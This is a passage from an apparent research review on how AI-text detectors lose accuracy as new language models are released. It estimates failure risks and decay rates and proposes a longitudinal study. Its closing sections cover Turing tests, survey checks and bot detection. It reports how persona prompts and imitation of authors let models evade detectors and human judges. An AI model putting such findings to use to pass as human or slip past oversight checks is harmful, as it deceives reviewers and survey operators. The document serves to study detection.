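Scores this close to 100% rule out full convergence, but they are a poor measure of whether the differences are shrinking. Suppose a detector's scores for human and machine texts follow two bell curves of equal width. The TPR at 1% FPR is practically 100% if their centres are eight standard deviations apart, 99.99% at six and 95% at four. The separation could therefore halve while the TPR fell by only five points. Gradual shrinkage would show up only in harder tests, where detectors make mistakes, or in direct measurements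 of the text.

### Model size

Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2023), in *From Text to Source*, ran an early test of whether larger models are harder to detect. They had about 50 open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, continue web documents from the first ten words. For each model, they trained a classifier on 800 of its continuations and 800 human texts, then tested it on text from all the other models.

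AUROC was lower on text from larger models, especially for classifiers trained on text from small models. Training on text from a model close in size to the largest ones improved detection of those models but worsened detection of small ones. The difference in size between the training and tested models therefore explains part of the drop. The rest is what theory predicts for models trained only to predict the next token, as most of these were.

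A much larger study found a weaker effect. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) generated 1.86 million texts with six open models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1, under 59 sampling settings. Their classifiers used only how predictable a text was to a separate language model and how rarely it repeated sequences of two to four words, and reached an average AUROC of about 0.97. Model size had a statistically significant effect within only one of the four model families, GPT-2, where larger models were harder to detect. The effect over all four families together was also significant but less than half as large. Llama 3.1 was the easiest of the six models to detect, with an AUROC of 0.99.

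The two results are compatible, because Antoun and colleagues' classifiers read the whole text and could use many more features, some of which may shrink as models get larger. Most smaller studies also found that text from larger models is somewhat harder to detect. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell with model size across the Llama 3 models in EvoBench. In *I know myself better, but not really greatly* (2025), small language models acting as judges had more trouble with text from large models than from small ones. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) reports the same pattern within the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, but it studied the numerical ratings that models give when they evaluate answers, so it is weak evidence about prose.

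Detection does not necessarily get harder with each release, because new releases also differ in how developers train them for chat. In the RAID benchmark, chat versions of Mistral and MPT were much easier to detect than the plain versions of the same size. Antoun and colleagues found that classifiers trained on text from chat models did poorly on plain models, while those trained on plain models did well on both. Chat training probably adds new patterns to a model's text without removing all the old ones, so a classifier that relies on the new patterns misses text that lacks them. Comparing a small plain model from 2019 with a large chat model from 2025 therefore mixes the opposing effects of model size and chat training.

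### Features that stayed and features that faded

Some features of machine text come from the sampling rule and persist however good the model is. Top-k and top-p sampling, for example, exclude some tokens that a human writer would choose. Garcés Arias and colleagues measured how often this happens by running human-written text through five open models and checking whether each rule would have allowed the writer's next token. Keeping only the ten most probable tokens excluded 18% of the writers' choices. Keeping 50 excluded 8%, as did top-p sampling with p set to 0.9.

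The excluded tokens often carry the meaning. In a separate test with three GPT-2 models, a limit of ten tokens excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

The effect of the sampling rule helps explain why some detectors transfer well across generations of models. Garcés Arias and colleagues trained their two-feature classifier only on text from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and it averaged an AUROC of 0.949 on five much newer open models. Classifiers trained on those newer models scored less than 0.002 higher. OpenAI's RoBERTa detector also learned from GPT-2 text, but it did little better than guessing on text from GPT-4 Turbo. The tests used different texts and models, but the contrast suggests that predictability and repetition stayed useful for detection longer than whatever else the RoBERTa detector had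 learned.

A developer could still shrink these features by changing the sampling rule. Raising the number of tokens kept from 1 to 15 lowered the classifier's AUROC from 0.988 to 0.924. For one Qwen2 model, dropping only tokens below a fixed probability lowered AUROC by up to 0.14 compared with top-p sampling, but the same kind of rule had mixed effects on GPT-2 XL. The study's newest models date from 2024, and its passages were at most 256 tokens long.

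Low intrinsic dimension has also faded as a feature of machine text. A language model can represent each token of a text as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the text's intrinsic dimension is an estimate of how many of those dimensions the points fill. According to Tolstykh and colleagues, text from earlier models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension than human text. In their own collection, the averages were 9.9 for machine text and 9.2 for human text in English, and 7.1 and 7.0 in Russian. Scores for individual English texts varied by about 1.7 around these averages, so the two groups overlapped heavily.

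A detector that looked for low intrinsic dimension would fail on these texts. But the trained detector caught 97.9% of the English machine texts in the same collection, so it still had plenty of other features to use.

### Marker words in scientific papers

Vocabulary has the longest public record of any feature, because scientific journals publish millions of abstracts. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. It extended each word's trend in 2021 and 2022 to predict the share of 2024 abstracts that would contain it, then compared that with the actual share. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted. "Potential", which was already common, exceeded its predicted share by 5.2 percentage points.

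In total, 379 style words were unusually frequent in 2024, and most of them were verbs. The COVID-19 pandemic had also changed the vocabulary of abstracts, but almost all the words that surged then described the subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir".

The excess gives a minimum for the share of abstracts that language models processed. If the share containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, models must have processed at least 5.2% of abstracts, assuming nothing else made the word more popular. Groups of words give a higher minimum. Kobak and colleagues got 13.6% from 291 rarer words and 13.4% from ten common ones, so they put the minimum for 2024 at 13.5%. The minimum was about 5% for abstracts from the United Kingdom and 20% for those from China and South Korea.

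This method misses assisted papers that happen to contain none of the words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, correct for much of this. Let $\beta$ be the share of papers written with a model's help, $q$ the share of all papers that contain a marker word, and $p_{\mathrm{H}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{AI}}$ the shares among unassisted and assisted papers. Then

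$$q=(1-\beta)\,p_{\mathrm{H}}+\beta\,p_{\mathrm{AI}},\qquad \beta=\frac{q-p_{\mathrm{H}}}{p_{\mathrm{AI}}-p_{\mathrm{H}}}\ge\frac{q-p_{\mathrm{H}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{H}}}$$

because $p_{\mathrm{AI}}$ can't exceed 1. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The simple excess is 17%, but the formula gives 0.17/0.67, or 25%. With a large enough set of words, nearly every assisted paper contains at least one, and the minimum comes close to the true share.

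By this method, the share of assisted abstracts rose from 31% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. By December 2025, 89% of full papers showed signs of assistance somewhere in the text. The estimates cover any help with writing or editing, so a paper can count even if people wrote most of it.

Almost all of the 379 words were still more common in 2025 than before ChatGPT, but some had begun to decline. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives the share of abstracts containing each of 80 such words in journals from MDPI, a large open-access publisher. The table's last column compares how far each word had risen since 2022 in each of the two most recent years.

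| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Rise by 2025 ÷ rise by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | about 0.3 |
| crucial | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% | 0.7 |
| pivotal | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.8 |
| underscores | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.0 |
| enhance | 3.2% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% | 1.5 |
| enhanced | 3.9% | 4.4% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 2.3 |
| robust | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 2.6 |

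Growing use of models would by itself make every marker word more common. If Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates also apply to MDPI's journals, the share of assisted abstracts grew about 1.7-fold from 2024 to 2025. A word that models overused to the same degree in both years should have a ratio of about 1.7. "Enhance" is close to that. "Delve", "crucial" and "pivotal" are far below it, so assisted abstracts contained them less often in 2025, while they contained "robust" and "enhanced" more often. Machine-assisted writing also avoids some words. For example, "thus" fell from 4.6% of abstracts in 2022 to 2.6% in 2025.

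Civil engineering shows a similar mix of old and new markers. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied Kobak and colleagues' original method to that field and estimated that models influenced 15.3% of abstracts in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025. The common words that best separated 2025 from 2022 were "enhance", "offer", "demonstrate", "address" and "insight". Only "enhance" and "insight" are closely related to any of the ten common words that Kobak and colleagues chose for biomedical abstracts in 2024.

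A word can also become less common because authors delete it. "Delve" became notorious as a sign of ChatGPT, and Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that people now avoid such words on purpose. A change in the vocabulary of published abstracts could therefore come from the models, the authors or both. No author edited Nakajima and Mizuno's rewrites, but the vocabulary in them also shifted sharply at some releases, so the models' own word choices have changed.

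### Wording that identifies a model

If newer models were losing their peculiarities, they should become harder to tell from each other as well as from people. Antoun and colleagues tested models from 2023, and one classifier had to pick the source of a text from 44 possibilities. Its F1 score was 17.7%, compared with about 2% for random guessing. It mostly confused models from the same family, particularly those of similar size. Human text was the easiest to recognise, and the classifier confused it mainly with text from a few models of 30 billion parameters or more. This again suggests that larger plain models write more like people.

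Later chat models have recognisable styles. Geng and Poibeau cite several studies, including Sun and colleagues (2025), that found consistent patterns of wording in different models and used them to identify a text's source. The judges that Desai and colleagues tested in late 2026 could still name the company behind almost any text from the three leading American developers.

The differences include small habits that have little to do with quality. Two people examined 40 pairs of rewrites for Nakajima and Mizuno. GPT-5 used more hyphens than the original in 30 of its rewrites, and Llama 4 Maverick did in 5. Llama used "our" more often than the original in 21, and GPT-5 did in 8. A new release can replace such habits with others without bringing the model's text any closer to human writing. Word choice alone still separates machine text from human text well, since the median TPR of Nakajima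 and Mizuno's word-based detector implies a TV of at least about 0.92.

### People writing more like models

Human writing could also become more like machine writing. If a word occurs in 4% of a model's sentences and its rate in human sentences rises from 1% to 2%, each use should add half as much to a word-based detector's score (log 2 instead of log 4). A detector that isn't updated would keep the old weight and wrongly flag more people, as can already happen when human style changes for other reasons.

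The best evidence that people are picking up words that models overuse comes from speech, where it is harder to use a model directly. Holzwarth and colleagues and Kobak and colleagues both cite a 2024 study by Yakura and colleagues that found signs of this influence in spoken language. Both teams expect it to change scientific writing less, and more slowly, than direct use of the models does. Some people deliberately avoid these words, which has the opposite effect, and Holzwarth and colleagues consider it unclear which tendency is stronger.

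Published writing is becoming more uniform. Before 2023, marker words were much rarer in biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025, they were about equally common in both groups. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute this to language models, which they estimate were used for 72% of papers in the first group and 37% in the second. Scientists' unassisted writing may not have changed.

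This makes it hard to measure convergence with recent texts. If a share $c$ of a supposedly human sample is really machine text of the kind under test, the measured distance shrinks to

$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{measured}}=(1-c)\,\mathrm{TV}$$

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. It labelled 9.1% of them partly or wholly machine-written. If models had written all of that 9.1% in full, a test that treated the whole sample as human would measure a true total variation distance (TV) of 0.99 as 0.90. Recent scientific abstracts would distort the result much more. Nakajima and Mizuno avoid the problem by using abstracts from before 2019, but their test therefore can't show whether people's writing has since become more like the models'.

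### Detectability and capability

The features of machine text have not followed a single trend. The gap in intrinsic dimension nearly closed, the effects of the sampling rule persisted through 2024, and new marker words partly replaced old ones. Detectability may therefore not fall steadily as models become more capable, and the one published comparison with a direct measure of capability found the opposite trend.

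Tolstykh and colleagues compared 23 models using their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. F1 scores measured how well two detectors found the machine-written passages in partly human texts. For every 100-point increase in Elo, F1 rose by 0.08 for one detector (p = 0.052) and by 0.10 for the other (p = 0.005). Text from the more highly rated models was slightly easier to find.

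The researchers suggest that more polished text may have a more distinctive style, but they warn against treating the result as causal. The detectors were better prepared for the highest-rated models because their training data contained many texts from those models and few from the weakest. The same problem affects the comparison by release date, in which one detector's F1 rose by 0.11 per year, because the oldest models in the test were rare in the training data. Those models were also small. Both detectors scored below 0.5 on models with at most 8 billion parameters, compared with about 0.83 and 0.86 on the leading commercial models, but the small models supplied only 32 of the 4,716 texts.

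Their second detector's scores did not rise significantly with release date, and the two detectors agreed only moderately about which models were hard to detect. A trend measured with a single detector may therefore depend as much on that detector as on the models.

A fairer comparison would train a separate detector for each model on the same amount of text, use passages short enough to cause errors, and include models of similar size but different capability. Nakajima and Mizuno's own-version detectors come closest, with equal training data for all 23 versions. But most of their scores are too close to 100% to show a trend, and the study does not compare the scores with any measure of capability.

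## Estimating a rate of decay from the published results

The studies of successive releases report detector accuracy for each version but do not calculate how fast it declines. The rates, intervals and waiting times below are new calculations from the published figures, except where a source is named.

### AUROC lost per year

The simplest estimate divides the change in AUROC between a family's first and last versions by the time between them. In EvoBench, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC fell by 0.256 between the Claude Haiku versions of 7 March and 22 October 2024. That is 229 days, or 0.627 years:

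$$\frac{-0.256}{0.627}=-0.41\text{ per year}$$

Yu and colleagues give exact dates for the OpenAI and Anthropic versions, except the "latest" GPT-4o, so the table's GPT-4o row stops at the November 2024 version. They give none for Llama or Qwen, so the Llama dates and the Qwen end date come from Nakajima and Mizuno, who list when the developers created the public repositories for the larger models. The Qwen row starts in February 2024, when Alibaba released Qwen1.5.

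| Family | Days | Fast-DetectGPT, change | Per year | RADAR, change | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 229 | −0.256 | −0.41 | −0.020 | −0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet | 236 | −0.094 | −0.15 | −0.076 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 191 | −0.065 | −0.13 | −0.031 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 to 3.3, 70 billion | 133 | −0.011 | −0.03 | +0.012 | +0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 301 | −0.016 | −0.02 | −0.073 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | about 220 | +0.032 | +0.05 | +0.022 | +0.04 |

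Fast-DetectGPT's rates range from a gain of 0.05 per year to a loss of 0.41. The six rates average a loss of 0.11, or 0.05 without Claude Haiku, but neither average describes any of the families well. If the Haiku rate continued, Fast-DetectGPT would do no better than chance within a year of the first version. At the GPT-4 rate, that would take about 15 years. The steepest declines also occur in different families for the two detectors, since Haiku's is the steepest for Fast-DetectGPT and one of the mildest for RADAR.

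All six periods are shorter than a year, so converting the losses to yearly rates magnifies small errors. When Yu and colleagues had three models write their texts again, Fast-DetectGPT's average changed by up to 0.012. Over the 133 days between the Llama versions, an error of that size would equal 0.03 per year, as much as the estimated loss.

The estimated rate also depends on the starting date. Fast-DetectGPT gained 0.007 on Claude Sonnet between February and June 2024, then lost 0.101 by October. Starting from June gives a loss of 0.30 per year, twice the figure in the table. For GPT-4, starting with the November 2023 version triples Fast-DetectGPT's annual loss to 0.06 and cuts RADAR's from 0.09 to 0.03.

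### The risk of failure at the next release

Another approach is to count failures. Nakajima and Mizuno tested 20 releases with detectors trained on all of the vendor's earlier versions. The detectors failed on two of them, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, so the estimated risk of failure per release is 10%.

Twenty releases are few, so the uncertainty is large. The upper end of an exact 95% interval is the risk $p$ at which two or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time:

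$$\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{20}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{20-i}=0.025$$

The solution is 32%. The lower end, where two or more failures would be equally unlikely, is 1%.

If the risk is the same at every release and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting through $k$ releases without a failure is $(1-p)^k$. At a risk of 10%, this chance falls to one half at

$$k=\frac{\log 0.5}{\log 0.9}\approx 6.6$$

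The median wait is therefore between six and seven releases. At the ends of the interval, it would be about two releases and more than fifty.

The count of two failures depends little on how failure is defined. The detectors caught 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites and at least 85.5% of those by each of the 18 releases that did not defeat them, so any cut-off between those values gives the same count. The detection threshold matters more. At a 5% FPR, detection of GPT-5's rewrites rises to 57.9%, so with a cut-off of 50% only Muse-Glimmer would count as a failure. That would halve the estimated risk and double the median wait to 13 or 14 releases.

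The risk of failure is unlikely to be constant, because some releases change a model far more than others. Four of the 20 releases began a new major number or name: GPT-5, Llama 4, Qwen3 and Muse-Glimmer. Both failures were among these four. If the two failures were placed at random, both would fall in this group only about 3% of the time. This suggests a risk nearer one half for a new generation and close to zero for the other 16 releases, although the exact intervals are 7% to 93% and 0% to 21%. The grouping is open to dispute, and it was easy to choose once the results were known. Yu and colleagues describe the move from GPT-4 to GPT-4o as a major architectural shift, and the detectors did not fail on that release.

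The outcomes are also not independent. OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models on the same day, and the detectors for all three were trained on the same earlier versions. Counting them as one release gives 2 failures in 18, or 11%. A failure also changes the next test, because the model that caused it is added to the training data. A change of style at one company can also spread to others. When Desai and colleagues asked language models which company's model had written a text, the models usually wrongly attributed text from Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude and text from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models to GPT. The researchers suggest that one possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output.

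The 10% figure does not apply to commercial products either. Pangram failed on GPT-5.4, which Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors had little trouble with. According to *SnapJudge*, Pangram 4 later labelled at most a quarter of the passages by GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 as machine-written or mixed, though these came from mathematical papers, an unusual kind of prose. There were at least two known failures in 2026, but a failure rate can't be calculated because nobody has published how many releases Pangram handled well on the same kinds of text.

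### Why one half-life does not fit

People often describe decay by a half-life, the time in which a quantity falls by half. For a frozen detector with half-life $h$,

$$\mathrm{TPR}(t)=\mathrm{TPR}(0)\cdot 2^{-t/h},\qquad h=\frac{t}{\log_2\left(\mathrm{TPR}(0)/\mathrm{TPR}(t)\right)}$$

The detector that Nakajima and Mizuno trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of GPT-5's rewrites, 25.8 months later. If its catch rate began at 100%, it halved at least 7.4 times, so its half-life was at most 3.5 months. The detector trained only on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of Qwen3.8's rewrites after 22.6 months. The same calculation gives it a half-life of 104 months, about 30 times as long, even though the detectors had the same design and used the same abstracts.

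A half-life of 3.5 months doesn't fit the GPT series on its own either. GPT-4 was the only OpenAI version in the study older than GPT-4 Turbo, so the detector trained on "all earlier versions" was the GPT-4 detector. GPT-4 Turbo came out almost ten months after GPT-4, and this detector caught at least 85.5% of its rewrites. With a half-life of 3.5 months, it would have caught about 14%, so most of the loss must have come later.

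The Qwen series looks more regular. The detector trained on Qwen2.5 caught 94.7% of Qwen3's rewrites after 7.3 months, which by the same reasoning implies a half-life of 93 months, close to the 104 months for the full period. But a half-life of eight or nine years is a long extrapolation from a loss of only 14 points in under two years, and one new generation like GPT-5 could invalidate it. Nakajima and Mizuno also note that the catch rates of their frozen detectors did not fall steadily from version to version.

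### Gradual decline or sudden failure

The maintenance a detector needs depends on whether its accuracy declines gradually or drops suddenly. If machine text differs a little more from the detector's training data each month, the vendor can retrain on a fixed schedule. A schedule helps little when accuracy holds until a particular release causes a sharp drop, so the vendor then has to test the detector whenever a new model appears.

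A sudden drop in TPR is not enough to choose between them, because a strict threshold can make a gradual change look sudden. In the bell-curve model of detector scores, with the human and machine centres $d$ standard deviations apart, a 1% FPR puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the human average, and

$$\mathrm{TPR}=\Phi(d-2.33)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $d$ falls in equal steps from 5 to 1, the TPR goes from 99.6% to 95%, 75%, 37% and 9%. The detector seems to collapse in the middle although the text has changed at a constant pace.

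Solving the formula for $d$ removes this effect. The table does so for detectors that had trained on all of the vendor's earlier versions.

| Release | Months since the vendor's previous version | TPR | Separation $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.1 | 99.2% | 4.7 |
| Qwen3 | 7.3 | 94.7% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 3.8 | 26.6% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.2 | 85.5% | 3.4 |
| Muse-Glimmer | 16.3 | 3.8% | 0.6 |

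The catch rates at FPRs of 0.5% and 5% give almost the same separations, 1.7 and 1.8 for GPT-5 and 0.6 at both rates for Muse-Glimmer, so the bell-curve assumption seems reasonable here. Both failures remain after the conversion. GPT-4.1, the version before GPT-5, had a separation of at least 3.4, so at least half of it disappeared in under four months. The gap before Muse-Glimmer was much longer, so Meta's models could have changed gradually over that time without anyone being able to observe it. But elapsed time can't be the whole explanation, because the detector frozen at Qwen2.5 still had a separation of 3.4 after almost 23 months.

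EvoBench has examples of both patterns. Fast-DetectGPT's loss on Claude Sonnet came entirely from the October 2024 update, as the sudden model predicts. On GPT-4o, it lost AUROC at 0.11 per year between May and August 2024 and at 0.14 per year from August to November, which is close to the steady decline the gradual model predicts. But the undated "latest" version was slightly easier to detect than the November version.

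The clearest gradual loss of accuracy is on human text. The 2010 classifier of Ren and colleagues wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences in 2010 and 26.6% in 2020, a rise of 1.25 percentage points per year. In the bell-curve model, human scores moved 0.45 standard deviations towards the machine side in those ten years, which would raise an FPR of 1% to about 3%. By comparison, Muse-Glimmer's separation was about 4 standard deviations below Llama 4's. The comparison is rough because one study scored sentences and the other whole abstracts, but it suggests that human writing drifts slowly and that new generations of models cause most of the loss of accuracy.

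The sudden-loss model therefore fits the largest losses better, though accuracy also declines slightly and gradually between them. Neither model predicts which release will cause the next failure.

### From releases to months

A wait measured in releases has to be converted into time to be useful to a journal editor. The average gap between OpenAI's releases was 131 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 64 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, according to the release dates listed by Nakajima and Mizuno. Some of this acceleration is an artefact, because they could only use models that were still available in September 2026. Their list omits two GPT-4 versions that EvoBench includes, from November 2023 and January 2024, and adding them reduces the earlier average to 98 days.

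If the three GPT-5.6 models are counted as one release, the risk of 2 in 18 gives a median wait of 5.9 releases. At 64 days per release, that is about a year for a detector that covers only OpenAI's models. At 98 days per release, it is about 19 months.

A journal receives text from many vendors' models, which shortens the wait until a detector fails on one of them. The three vendors in the study together released models on nine dates in the year to 9 August 2026. At that pace, the median wait for a failure on any of their models is about eight months. Across the 95% interval for the risk of failure, that median ranges from about two months to more than five years.

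If nine models were released a year and each had an 11% risk of causing a failure, a detector would fail once a year on average. Pangram's corrected version came out 74 days after GPT-5.4. If every repair took that long, a detector would be unreliable on at least one current model for about a fifth of the year. This estimate is only an illustration, because it combines a failure rate from one kind of detector with a repair time from another.

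A detector expected to cover more models would fail more often. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models from 13 developers, released over about 29 months. That is roughly 2.5 a month, counting only leading models. If a detector had a 10% chance of failing on each new model, the median wait for a first failure would be less than three months. Training on text from many vendors may lower the risk, but it did not prevent either of the two known failures.

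A new model matters to a journal only once authors use it, and the best evidence on how quickly they adopt and stop using models is indirect. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. A language model classified the citations as either background references or use of a model in the research. For each model, Trišović fitted a curve to the number of papers using it each year and measured the time from release to peak use and the lifespan, defined as how long use stayed above half its peak. Models released in 2019 peaked after 4.0 years and those released in 2023 after 1.5. With each later release year, the time to peak fell by 27% and the lifespan by 23%. At that rate, lifespans would halve about every two years and eight months.

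Part of the shortening may come from the cut-off at the end of 2025. A model released in 2023 had only three years of data, so a late peak could not yet appear. Trišović left out models whose use was still rising and repeated the analysis on models with at least four years of data. The yearly reduction in time to peak was then 18%, a third smaller than the original estimate but still clearly different from zero. The study counts models used as research tools, for example to classify documents, and excludes help with writing. Authors may switch writing assistants faster than research models because they have no experiment to repeat with the old one.

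When people adopt a new model gradually, a detector's sudden failure on that model can look like a slow decline. Suppose a detector catches 99% of one model's text and none of its successor's. When the successor writes 10% of the machine text that a journal receives, the detector catches 89% of that text. At 50% it catches about half, and at 90% only about 10%. An editor who tracks the overall catch rate would see it fall steadily over many months and might blame the detector's age, although a single release caused the whole decline. To notice the failure early, someone has to test the detector separately on the new model's text.

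### Biases in the published record

Several features of the published studies push these estimates up or down, and they don't necessarily cancel out.

EvoBench's baselines are the versions that earlier benchmarks used most, and they may be unusually easy to detect. Suppose five versions differ at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in AUROC and no trend. If the easiest to detect becomes the baseline, the other four will average 0.07 lower, which is about as large as Fast-DetectGPT's loss on GPT-4o. The actual bias is probably smaller, since the baseline for GPT-4 was not the version that Fast-DetectGPT detected best.

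Retired models distort the failure count as well as the pace of releases. If detectors had not failed on the two missing GPT-4 versions, the risk would be 2 in 22, or 9%. Nakajima and Mizuno also excluded OpenAI's separate line of reasoning models, which is a more serious gap. GPT-5 was the first version in their series to reason before answering, but OpenAI had released reasoning models well before it. If reasoning caused the change in style, detectors may have failed months earlier on a model outside the series, and a detector trained on that model might have worked on GPT-5.

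Differences in prompts between studies can look like decay. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed none of the plainly prompted texts but 48% of Gemini's imitations of scientific authors. If one study had used plain prompts in 2025 and another had used imitation in 2026, comparing them would suggest a collapse in accuracy that new models did not cause. Any estimate that combines studies with different prompts, including a trend line through published miss rates, has this weakness.

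Using the same test texts for each version makes comparisons fairer but limits what can be inferred about other kinds of text. All 20 outcomes in the failure count depend on abstracts from one journal and on thresholds set with the same human texts, so an oddity in those abstracts would affect every outcome. The exact interval of 1% to 32% accounts for chance in a sample of releases but not for this shared dependence, so the uncertainty about other genres is larger.

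A detector's training data can reverse the apparent trend. Tolstykh and colleagues found higher scores on newer models, probably because the oldest ones were rare in the detector's training data.

Selective publication may be the largest bias, and nobody can measure it from the published results. Suppose detectors fail on two of 20 model releases, a rate of 10%. If researchers write up both failures but only three of the 18 successes, the published failure rate will be 40%. If a vendor publishes all the successes but only one failure, it will be about 5%. Nakajima and Mizuno largely avoid this problem within their own study because they set rules for which versions to include and report every result.

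### A study that would measure the rate

The detectors in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) nearly matched the best published accuracy on familiar text but did much worse on new generators and genres. The paper calls for longitudinal testing on newly released models. Such a study would need to settle most design choices before the first new model appears.

The researchers would first freeze several detectors, including zero-shot, trained and commercial ones, and record the exact version of each. Vendors retire old versions, so the researchers would need an agreement to keep the frozen commercial versions available. They would also publish a rule for which releases count, such as every general-purpose text model from a list of developers, including small and reasoning models. They would define failure in advance, for example as a TPR below 50% at a 1% FPR on text where a newly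 trained detector reaches at least 90%.

On the day of each release, the team would then:

1. Generate texts from the new model with a fixed set of prompts in several genres, including writing from scratch, rewriting and light editing. About 400 texts for each combination would keep the standard error of the TPR to 2.5 points or less. The team would archive everything, so that later detectors could be tested on models that no longer exist.
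2. Run all the frozen detectors on these texts, and run the current commercial versions again after one week, one month and three months to measure how long repairs take.
3. Train a new detector of the same design on the new model's text, to separate mismatch from convergence.
4. Generate a second batch with the same prompts, to show how much the results vary by chance.

The human texts need as much care as the machine texts. An FPR of 1% has a standard error of 0.8 points when measured on 150 human texts, but only 0.14 points on 5,000. One set of human texts should stay the same throughout, so that changes in the TPR can't come from the threshold, and a new set each year would track drift in human writing. Desai and colleagues show why the new texts need verified authors. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 documents (0.01%) that people had almost certainly written. It also flagged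 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, but nobody can tell how many of those flags were errors. For at least part of each new set, writers would have to work under supervision.

The slowest part would be waiting for enough releases. To estimate a failure risk of around 10% to within 5 points either way, the study would need

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.1\times 0.9}{0.05^2}\approx 138$$

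independent releases. At 2.5 leading models a month, that would take more than four and a half years. An accuracy of 10 points either way needs only about 35 releases, or 14 months. The team could learn more from each release by analysing the separation $d$ as well as counting failures, since a separation that shrinks over several releases would give a warning before the TPR collapses.

To compare the gradual and sudden models of decay fairly, researchers would fit both to the results for the language models released so far and record their predictions for the next release before testing detectors on it. They would also publish the results for every release, including the many that left detector accuracy unchanged.

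## Other oversight that relies on AI behaving unlike people

Like text detectors, several other checks work only while AI behaves differently from people. Online survey companies look for respondents who answer or type unlike a person. Websites use CAPTCHAs (puzzles or background scores meant to stop automated visitors) and other bot-detection software. Account monitoring compares an account's current activity with its owner's past activity. Detecting coordinated fake accounts involves looking for groups that act more alike than unrelated people would. All these checks now face AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them read web pages, click and type.

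Few published studies test the same check of this kind on successive models, so the research doesn't provide a rate of decline like those for text detectors. It does show which differences between AI and people have disappeared and which remain.

### Turing tests

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 games in which a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when its prompt told it to play an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time when the prompt was minimal. They chose GPT-4o, also with a minimal prompt, 21% of the time, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. The persona made more difference than the change from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

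The conversations could be told apart despite the judges' mistakes. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested other judges on 557 pairs of these transcripts. The commercial detector GPTZero correctly picked the human in 89.4% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 77.9%, and people in 54.6%. The persona cut Opus's accuracy from 95.8% to 59.0% but hardly affected GPTZero's. The bound on AUROC also limits accuracy on such pairs, so GPTZero's result implies a total variation distance of about 0.5 or more between human and machine transcripts.

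GPTZero did worst on ELIZA, with an accuracy of 59.0%, although Opus and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time. ELIZA's replies are crude, but they don't resemble the language-model text that GPTZero was trained on. GPTZero's accuracy was low because of this mismatch, not because ELIZA's text had become more like human writing.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) measured the two causes separately. People and GPT models explained the motives of characters in short stories, and more than 3,800 people then judged pairs of answers, one human and one machine. A simple classifier using 12 features, such as length, typos and punctuation, picked out the human answer 98.3% of the time against GPT-4 and 92.5% against GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones on these features, mainly because they exceeded human answers in length by less than GPT-4's did.

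Human judges lost far more accuracy than the classifier. Their sensitivity, on a scale where 0 means guessing, fell from 1.36 to 0.77 when they had to find the machine's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to find the person's. GPT-5 scored at least 2.0 on both tasks with the same kind of answers. The study therefore found some convergence, but people also missed usable evidence. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), about a leading model that passed a Turing test in Finland, similarly attributes such results partly to the prompt and to how well the judges understand AI.

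### Survey respondents

Survey researchers designed most of their checks to catch inattentive people, as *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out. A typical check tells the respondent to choose a particular answer. Language models follow such instructions more reliably than distracted people do, so passing the check no longer suggests that the respondent is human.

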